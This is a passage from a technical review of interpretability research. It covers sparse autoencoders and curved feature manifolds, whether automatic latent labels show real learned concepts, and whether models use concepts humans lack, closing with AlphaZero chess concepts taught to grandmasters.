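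That last assumption matters even for a circle. With positive weights, two latents can represent only the points between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three latents in its plane. But among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 with each other, and the condition for k = 2 requires this value to be less than 0.33. An ordinary SAE therefore can't cover such a circle with latents in its plane and also meet the condition.

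An SAE that does not capture a manifold may still tile it, with different latents covering different regions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, few latents are active at any point and they hardly overlap, for example with one latent per day. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active in each region, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. They compare tiling to place cells in the brain, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular location.

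### A benchmark with known shapes

To see when each pattern occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Each data point was the sum of four 128-dimensional points, each from a different manifold. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million of these points and varied the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

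For each manifold, they selected the few latents that best explained its contribution and measured how much of it those latents could reconstruct. With the fewest active latents, unrelated manifolds shared latents. With a moderate number, a compact group of latents covered each manifold. With the most, many redundant latents were active at every point (dilution).

Reconstruction from small groups was best with about four active latents, which is surprisingly few. The eight shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten active latents. The groups were clearest in the pattern of joint activity with 8–16 active latents, which fits that estimate better. The benchmark thus shows that the number of active latents matters, but it doesn't identify a single best value.

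### What SAEs do with real manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. They again tried to reconstruct each manifold from a small group of latents. The reconstructions kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number needed for capture, so they conclude that current SAEs mostly dilute manifolds.

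Part of this may come from using only positive weights. Capture allows two latents for a circle, but even the cross, which describes the circle perfectly, needs four. However, the restriction to positive weights would not explain why the improvement continued so far.

Some of the latents were easy to understand. On the weekday manifold, different latents responded most strongly to different days. On the year manifold, some latents were active on years with the same last digit, and others carried information about the decade. However, neither "ends in 7" nor "the 1980s" shows that the years form a continuous curve.

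### Finding groups from joint activity

If a manifold is spread over many latents, researchers have to work out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others, and is zero if there is none. If the coupling is positive, the two tend to be active together, and if it is negative, they tend to exclude each other. An algorithm then searches for groups of latents with strong couplings of either sign.

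The signs of the couplings should indicate how the SAE represents a manifold. Capture gives mostly positive couplings, shattering gives mostly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture. The cross would look partly diluted by this measure, because neighbouring arms are often active together and opposite arms never are.

The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of joint activity separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions separated them less clearly, although Engels and colleagues had used it to find the weekday circle. In that case, the weekday latents may have had similar directions because each included a component shared by all days. The comparison is too small to rank the measures in general.

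The full method also recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and suggested a new one for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. But mutual exclusion is hard to detect for rare concepts. Two independent latents, each active on one token in 10,000, would both be active on only about five of 500 million tokens. Finding no overlap is weak evidence of a link, because an SAE with 33,000 latents has more than 500 million pairs to check, and some unrelated pairs could show no overlap by chance.

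### How much of the trouble with SAEs does geometry explain?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved geometry explains three common complaints about SAEs: different runs learn different latents, steering with single latents works poorly, and many latents are hard to label.

The rotating cross shows how geometry could cause unstable dictionaries. It also fits the finding that unstable latents from different runs share a region of activation space. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE, rather than different seeds, and found that decoder directions matched poorly across types, while activity on points from one manifold matched well. Some of that agreement is unavoidable, because any SAE that reconstructs a curve accurately has to preserve its shape. Many unstable latents in GPT-2 respond to spellings, which don't obviously form a curve, so geometry probably explains some of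 the instability, but nobody has measured how much.

The argument about steering is that adding one latent pushes the activation vector off the curve. On the circle, adding the "Tuesday" latent at full strength to Monday gives a vector that points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as long as it should be. But adding "Tuesday" without removing "Monday" would also fail if the two days had unrelated directions, so the failure doesn't require a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compare curved and straight paths between centroids, but don't test steering with single latents. A direct test would replace the active day latent with another and compare the result with moving along the fitted curve.

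A dictionary that comes closer to capturing the geometry can be harder to label. The cross comes closest to capture, but its arms are hard to name. Shattering the circle gives each day its own latent, with an obvious label. Someone who wants readable latents might therefore prefer an SAE that misses the geometry. Dilution could still produce latents that are both partial and hard to name. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether labels improve when one label describes a whole group of latents.

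### Is the weekday circle continuous?

All these definitions assume that the points between known values are meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this assumption for the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They concluded that the days behave like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

They moved activation vectors around the fitted circle in equal steps, but at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day's position and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, the change was smoother. Little computation remains after layer 28, so a mixture of two days there can turn almost directly into a mixture of two answers. Smooth steering late in the network is therefore weak evidence that the model represents values between the days.

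Time of day is an obvious candidate for such values. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" moved a day slightly towards the day before, and "very late" towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts in Llama, but clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by 1.1 to 1.8 hours.

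Uncertainty between two days did not produce vectors in the gaps either. As a sentence became less certain, the vector moved along one day's spoke towards the centre, not around the circle. In ordinary web text, the words before a weekday shifted the vectors for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the vectors formed seven clusters with little between them.

These results fit a dictionary with one latent per day, whose activity could also indicate how certain the day is. They are less conclusive about the network itself. The step-like pattern arises partly because the model has separate output tokens for the seven days, although some of it remained when the researchers removed those tokens from the measurement. The researchers also note that weekdays are already discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

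### The case for single directions

Many concepts may lie along single directions rather than curves. Engels and colleagues list earlier studies that found single directions for whether a statement is true, the state of squares on a game board, and quantities such as longitude and year of birth. Their own search found few interpretable features with more than one dimension. They say their method may have missed some, or there may not be many.

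*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* doubts that directions are the basic units of a network but accepts that some directions have a clear meaning. It notes that researchers have used them to understand parts of an image classifier and rebuild those parts by hand. The additive mixture of manifolds includes single directions as a special case. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many concepts need more than one direction, and whether the model uses the shapes those concepts form.

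Irreducibility tests cannot settle this. Any straight line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon, so seven separate clusters in a plane can score as a two-dimensional feature even if the points between them have no meaning. Finding a circle also doesn't show that the model uses it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others in which Llama had circles for cyclic concepts but did not use them for its calculations, which makes the earlier interventions on the circle harder to interpret.

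Colour would be a better test, because people do write about shades between blue and green. If the surface is continuous, text about turquoise should produce activation vectors between those for blue and green. Steering an early layer's activations to the same place should make the model describe turquoise. If its answers instead switch abruptly from one named colour to the next, a separate direction for each name would describe the model better.

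Block-sparse featurizers, a newer kind of SAE that activates small groups of latents together, offer a way to estimate how common manifolds are. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tests them, and *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the selection rule, which keeps the k groups whose weights have the greatest overall length. Rotating the directions within a group does not change that length, so the selection does not depend on their angle.

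On artificial data made from several manifolds, which is exactly the structure these models assume, they recovered each manifold almost as well as possible, while a TopK SAE explained only about 53% of the variance. On a real network, a researcher could allow several dimensions for every group and count how many groups use more than one. If most use only one, single directions are enough for most of what the network represents.

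## Whether a readable label shows that a human concept was found

Automatic label scores measure how well a label describes the passages that activate a latent. A high score for the label "legal text" therefore only partly supports the conclusion a reader will probably draw, that the network has a concept of legal text and uses it. The score does not show whether the latent covers the whole concept, whether the network learned the concept in training, or whether later layers use it.

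### Good labels from untrained networks

If label scores measured what a network has learned, a network with random weights should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one with the weights from before training, one with new random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one with new random weights but the trained token vectors. As a control, they also ran the trained model with each token's vector replaced by a new random one every time the token appeared.

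The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each version, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as dimensions. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE. To score each label, they marked tokens in passages and had the language model use the label to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest model. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. A poor SAE can also get good label scores. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only four active latents and a small dictionary reconstructed activations much worse than the others but had similar label scores. Too little training did lower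 the scores, slightly in the earliest layers and sharply in later ones.

A random network can produce readable latents because text is already made of distinct, mostly rare words. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum x = Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. Then

Wx = Σᵢ zᵢ(Waᵢ)

The directions change, but the few active weights zᵢ stay the same, so an SAE can still find them. This holds exactly only for a linear layer, but in toy experiments with a ReLU network, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers preserve sparse structure and may add to it.

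The example latents fit this explanation. In the random versions, one latent was active on "small", another on "tasks" and another on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest". Some labels were far too abstract. For example, a latent active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark" had a label about people or entities with authority over something. But "small" is a human concept, and the label is accurate for a latent that detects it. The score cannot distinguish a concept that the network learned from one that was already present in its input.

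Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. If pᵥ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on token v, its token entropy is

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

A latent's entropy over tokens is zero if it responds to one token, and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. The largest trained model, unlike its random versions, also had latents with both high entropy and good label scores. High entropy alone means little, since the control's latents had high entropy but no good labels.

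Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control on GPT-2 and also tested whether latents were stable when SAEs were retrained with new seeds. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still get high label scores, even though the share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds.

The size of the dictionary may explain part of the collapse. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and these SAEs had 16,384 latents. If a random network represents little besides the identity of each token, each run has only enough latents for about a third of the tokens, and different runs may cover different ones. A much larger dictionary might then be stable even on a random network, so the stability test needs a random control at each dictionary size.

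### Random parts inside the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had its decoder directions fixed at random values, and the second had its encoder fixed at random values. The third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder directions only slightly, keeping each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

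The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. For the probing score, the researchers picked the latents that best predicted a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and used them to classify new texts. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the editing score, they replaced some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score is high if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

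| Version | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The average label score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on all these measures, so a good score does not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

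This comparison is weaker evidence about labels than it appears, because the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. A label describes when a latent is active, and the encoder determines that. The decoder is also only partly random. The 0.8 cosine limit lets each direction turn by up to 37° from its random start, so a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The SAE with a frozen encoder is the fairer control for labels, because its latents respond to random directions. Only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7.

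However, the editing result does not depend on that freedom to turn, because the score was still 0.681 when the researchers required a cosine of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18°. The editing test lets a trained mask choose any set of latents to swap, so many poorly aligned latents can produce a good score together. Such a score does not support the label of any one latent in the set. At layer 19, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish them.

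Probing also favours large dictionaries, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Still, the overall results don't show that the frozen SAEs match the fully trained ones. The researchers made 30 comparisons between fully trained and frozen versions of two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30. They were also significantly better at probing with the best latent in 21 and at editing in 20, even though each comparison had only three seeds per version.

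Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction is evidence that the latents are right. They used artificial data generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. This is a hard test because random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.1, far more overlap than in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct fairly well with mostly wrong directions.

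### A correct label can hide most of the misses

A latent's precision is the share of its activations that fit the label. Its sensitivity is the share of the concept's examples that activate it. Suppose a latent is active on one-tenth of legal passages and on nothing else. For the label "legal text", its precision is 100%, but its sensitivity is only 10%.

An ordinary label test would not reveal that the latent misses nine out of ten legal passages. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, mix 50 passages that activate a latent with 50 random ones that do not. A judge who knows the label would get the 50 active passages right. Fewer than 1% of the others would be legal text, so the judge would make about one mistake in every two tests, for an average score of 99.5%.

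Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to measure the misses directly. They collected 15 short passages that activate a latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They did not give GPT-4.1-mini a label for the latent, so a bad label could not lower this score.

They applied this to an SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Most well-labelled latents therefore passed, but the label score was a poor guide to which would fail, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

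Poor imitation can explain only a small part of the new passages' failures to activate a latent. Human annotators compared both new passages and real activating passages with real examples, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79% of the 62 new passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages.

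Sensitivity fell with dictionary size, from an average of 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. At a given size, SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity. Both trends fit absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs, although Tian and colleagues did not test for this cause. Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to reduce absorption, also had lower sensitivity at larger sizes.

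These averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are. The researchers excluded latents that activated too rarely to supply 15 passages, and those that often became inactive when the passages were shortened. In the million-latent SAEs, this removed 79% of the latents. GPT-4.1-mini also imitates passages that already activate the latent. If a "legal text" latent is active on contracts but never on court judgments, the examples contain no judgments, and the imitations will probably contain none either. The latent could then score 100% while missing a whole category of legal text.

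The method measures how reliably a latent responds to more examples of the kind it already responds to. To find out whether the latent covers a human concept, researchers need examples chosen without looking at the latent. Chanin and colleagues had such examples for first letters, because a word's spelling is easy to check. For a concept such as deception, people would first have to agree on what counts as an example.

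### Unequal importance of latents

Most studies score a random sample of latents and take the average, which gives every latent the same weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that this is wrong if people use latents to explain a model's behaviour, because a few latents account for much of the activity. They measure the *dominance* of latent i on input x as its share of the total:

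ρᵢ(x) = |zᵢ(x)| / Σⱼ |zⱼ(x)|

Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the 10 most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activity on an input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Latents are redundant here if their decoder directions are nearly identical.

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents, of which 10 have a label score of 0.5 and the rest score 0.9. The plain average is 0.8996. If the 10 low-scoring latents account for 30% of the activity, the average weighted by share of activity is 0.78. A random sample of 200 latents would usually contain none of the 10, so neither the plain average nor inspecting the sample would reveal the problem.

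This and the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable latents have better labels than unstable ones can both be true, even though stable latents are active more often. The stable group contains thousands of latents, and the average one is active on well under 1% of tokens, while Zhang and Wang discuss only the handful that are active most often.

A label test can also miss multiple meanings in rare latents. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but is active on only about one token in 10,000. A random sample of test passages will probably mention neither, so the judge can score perfectly by predicting no activity, regardless of the label.

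Zhang and Wang place these tests in a framework based on what they call atomic interpretable units, the basic parts in terms of which people explain a model's output. A good set of units should meet five criteria:

- No two units represent the same concept.
- Every relevant concept has a unit.
- Each unit represents only one concept.
- No unit is permanently inactive.
- Few units are active on any one input.

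These criteria reasonably specify a vocabulary for explanation, but the network need not be organised that way. They require a fixed set of concepts at a chosen level of detail, and nothing in the network determines whether "dog" or "poodle" is the right level. Weekdays represented on a circle can also be described in several valid ways, some using latents that do not correspond to single days. Zhang and Wang accept that meeting the criteria would not show that later layers use the units. The same limit applies to dominance, because a latent can be very active with little effect on the output.

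### What people understand

In most of these studies, a language model both writes the label and judges it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, instead tested how well people understood latents from six vision transformers. Two were supervised models, trained to assign images to labelled categories. The other four were general-purpose foundation models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text.

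The researchers trained TopK SAEs on each model's final representation and selected the latents that mattered most to an image classifier built on that representation. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a latent, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that activated it. Some then clicked where on a new image they expected the latent to be active. Others described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

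A click on a spot with average activity scores 50, and a click on the most active spot scores 100. CLIP measured how well each description fitted the images (chance level is 0.19), and a separate language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The table gives median scores. ViT-B is the supervised model that matches the foundation models in size.

| Model | Training | Location | Fit of description | Agreement | Confidence |
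|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the latents of ViT-B better than those of all four foundation models, by every measure except their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, yet they were worst at predicting where its latents would be active, and their descriptions of those latents agreed least. People's confidence in a description is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

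Colin and colleagues found no correlation between a model's interpretability and its performance on any of the tasks they examined. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship in either direction. The result is better evidence that more capable models don't necessarily have readable latents than that capability and interpretability are unrelated.

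Two other properties did correlate with interpretability. People did better with models whose latents were active in small regions of the image, and with models that grouped images into broad categories as people do. The same properties also predicted how well people described the latents, so the first result may not be fully explained by the clicking task, where a small target is easier to recognise.

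Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier test, in which people chose which of two new images activates a unit. Participants could often succeed by working out what the unit did *not* respond to. Even when the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative images, people chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the vision model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32. Earlier researchers had rated ResNet-50 as easier to understand because people chose correctly 83% of the time, against 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32's score is further above its new baseline.

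### The case for trusting labels

Labels from trained networks may still be meaningful despite the results of the random controls. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from a trained model than from a random one. Their entropy results support this, since some latents in the trained model respond to many different words and still have accurate labels. They also cite work on chess by Karvonen and others, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A chess concept such as a fork depends on the arrangement of several pieces, so a random network cannot simply pass it on from a single input token.

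Stable latents, which carry most of the signal for GPT-2's predictions, also have better labels. Gerasimov and colleagues had a judge use each latent's label to predict whether the latent was active in each of 14 passages. Stable latents received perfect scores about 4.5 times as often as unstable ones. Perfect scores are more informative than averages here because, by the paper's description, 12 of the 14 passages activate the latent, so a judge who always predicted activity would score about 86%.

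Causal tests can support a label more directly, as long as they target what the label describes. Chanin and colleagues did this by tracing the effect of the "short" latent to the direction that carries the first letter of "short". A general drop in performance would not have supported their interpretation, because removing almost any active part of a network can make its predictions worse.

### Which tests together would justify a label

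To claim that a language model has and uses a latent for legal text, researchers would first need to show that the label predicts the latent's activity on new passages, including near misses such as formal business letters. They would then need to measure how much legal text the latent misses, using contracts, statutes and judgments chosen without reference to it. If the latent is active only on the contracts, "contracts" is the better label.

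Next, they would compare the latent with the best one from an SAE trained on the same network with random weights. The latent from the trained network should do clearly better on legal passages that share few words, since even a random network can supply detectors for "plaintiff" and "hereinafter". Retraining the SAE with other seeds would show whether the latent depends on the choice of seed. They would match latents across runs by activity as well as direction, because the same information can appear in different directions in two runs.

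Showing that the model *uses* the concept also requires an intervention. Researchers would predict the effect of changing only this latent, then make the change. For example, they might predict that the model will become less likely to continue a contract in legal language but will still identify the parties correctly. As a baseline, they would make changes of the same size to random latents. The intervention should also keep the activations close to those that ordinary text produces, because a model can respond to an artificial change along a direction it never uses when processing ordinary text.

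Weaker claims need fewer tests. If a latent is used only to detect legal text, it is enough to test its precision and sensitivity on independent examples, and it does not matter whether the model uses the latent. A latent that passes every test except the seed test may still reflect something the model uses, but it is only one of several ways to describe it. None of the studies discussed here has applied all of the tests to the same set of latents.

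## Whether models use concepts that people lack

The tests for "legal text" check whether a given label fits a latent, so they cannot be applied to a latent that nobody can label. A latent may lack a label because it blends several features or because it appears in only one training run. It may also correspond to a feature that the network uses but that people have no concept for.

### Unnamed, unwieldy and untranslatable concepts

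An *unnamed* concept is one that people could learn but have no word for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which has separate words for lighter and darker blue. An English speaker who calls both "blue" can learn the difference from a few paint samples.

An *unwieldy* concept has parts that people can understand and check individually, but too many to keep in mind at once. For example, a bank's network might represent a type of risky borrower using 300 facts, each of which matters more or less depending on the others.

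An *untranslatable* concept would stay out of reach however long the explanation and however many examples a person studied.

Machines understand some concepts that people do not. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call such a concept alien if nobody could effectively translate it into human terms. They conjecture that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour.

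They call a general form of this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version holds that people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, and the weak version holds that they can understand most of it. Both assume that people have enough time, good explanations and memory aids, so unwieldy concepts count as understandable and only untranslatable ones count as alien. The weak version could be true even if people could not understand some concepts that matter only in rare situations, because those concepts have little effect on average behaviour.

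Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either version is true. They hope for a proof modelled on computing, where any universal computer can simulate any other. One weakness of this analogy is that simulating a network does not require understanding it. Given enough time, a person could calculate GPT-2's next word by hand without knowing why the network produced it. A proof would therefore need a definition of understanding that requires more than the ability to carry out the calculations.

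Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the opposite view. They treat a property as any way of dividing the possible activation vectors into two groups. If there are infinitely many possible vectors, there are uncountably many properties but only countably many finite descriptions. Most properties therefore have no finite description in any language.

However, the paper acknowledges that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that no network uses, and that real networks have finitely many states. A vector of 768 numbers stored in 16 bits each has 2^12,288 possible values, so every property has a finite description, though usually an extremely long one. A property that a trained network computes has a shorter description, because the network's weights specify how to compute it. The argument therefore allows for concepts that are unwieldy to describe, but gives little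 reason to expect any that are impossible to translate.

### Searching for what people already know

Pierucci and colleagues use the name *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. Xeno-interpretability is the study of such distinctions. If M is everything a model represents and H is the part that people can interpret, the remainder is

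X = M \ H

X compares the lack of known examples of non-human concepts in models to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations in such a large universe. Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts such as sentiment, refusal and place names.

Their explanation is that researchers mostly look for familiar things. A probe needs examples that people have labelled, and a steering vector usually starts from a trait they have chosen. If researchers trained probes for 100 familiar concepts and found 95 of them, they could get that result whether the network had 200 features or a million.

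SAEs are less vulnerable to this problem, because an SAE learns its latents before anyone labels them. But researchers usually judge an SAE by how well people or language models can label its latents, and even a label given with confidence can mislead. If researchers discard low-scoring latents as noise, they may discard unfamiliar features too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that SAEs still depend on human theory, since anyone who uses one assumes that features are sparse and linear.

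If models use unfamiliar concepts, a biased search would explain why researchers have not found them, but it is not evidence that such concepts exist. To find such evidence, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for an internal structure that researchers can locate reliably in many contexts and that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it. The available labels for this structure should also remain poor or inconsistent even though the structure stays the same. Random directions of matching size would again serve as a baseline.

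The paper's examples are hypothetical. One is a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might group them by something more exact. Other examples involve points halfway between unrelated ideas, such as love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Such a point always exists geometrically, but a model may not use it, as with the gaps between weekdays in Llama.

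### What could count against untranslatable concepts

The hypothesis is hard to test because it requires poor labels, and a poor label shows only that nobody has understood the structure yet. Explaining a candidate would rule out only that candidate, so a finite search cannot refute the claim that at least one untranslatable concept exists. Nor could any experiment show that a particular candidate will never be explained.

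Claims about how much these concepts matter are easier to test. Researchers could take a random sample of stable latents that have large effects on a model's output, without looking at their labels. People would study each latent for as long as they liked, then predict when it would be active on new inputs and what changing it would do. If the share of latents they failed to predict kept falling towards zero as they spent more time, this would count against the idea that much of the computation depends on untranslatable concepts.

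A share that levelled off well above zero would be harder to interpret, because it could include both unwieldy concepts and untranslatable ones. Written notes should help people with the unwieldy ones, so comparing results with and without notes might separate some of them from the rest. The notes would have to be much shorter than the network itself, because otherwise someone could predict everything by running the network on a laptop, without understanding any of it.

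Existing evidence slightly favours the view that models use concepts people have, since the stable latents that contribute most to GPT-2's predictions also have better labels. But this evidence covers only what the SAE reconstructs, and any unfamiliar concepts could be in the reconstruction error.

### Patterns in images that people barely see

Image classifiers are an early example of networks using information that people overlook. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite 2019 work by Ilyas and others on adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

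Ilyas and others tested whether these changes contain real information about the classes. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until a classifier identified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat" in a new training set. To a person, most of this set looked mislabelled. Yet new classifiers trained on it did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The slight patterns introduced by the alterations must therefore also help to predict the class in ordinary photographs. The researchers called these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

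These patterns are hard to see, but people might be able to learn what they are if a program amplified them. Two later findings, both from 2023, also make the patterns seem less alien. Veerabadran and others reported that when people had to say which of two altered images looked more like a certain class, their choices leaned slightly in the same direction as the classifier's mistakes. Li and others found that non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained without class labels. Some of the difference between people and classifiers may therefore come from training networks only to sort images into categories.

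### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector v that solves

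minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

where zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. The vector therefore measures something that the preferred line has more of at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a practical version has to exclude it.

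To favour advanced concepts, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, whose chess ratings differed by 75 points, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested whether it chose the same moves as the final version in new positions. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

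A novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The filter kept a concept if activations from AlphaZero's own games reproduced the concept's vector better than activations from top-level human games did. At one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the board positions in the two sets of games spanned almost the same number of dimensions.

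This is fairly weak evidence that the concepts were new to people. Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network, so the filter measures only what human games contain, and a grandmaster may well understand a plan that is seldom played.

In the human experiment, each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words.

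| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

The four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. Such a large gain would be unlikely to happen by chance if both sets of puzzles were equally hard, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The control network was trained on random AlphaZero positions, but there was no equivalent control group of players, because all four studied the concept puzzles. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style of play in general.

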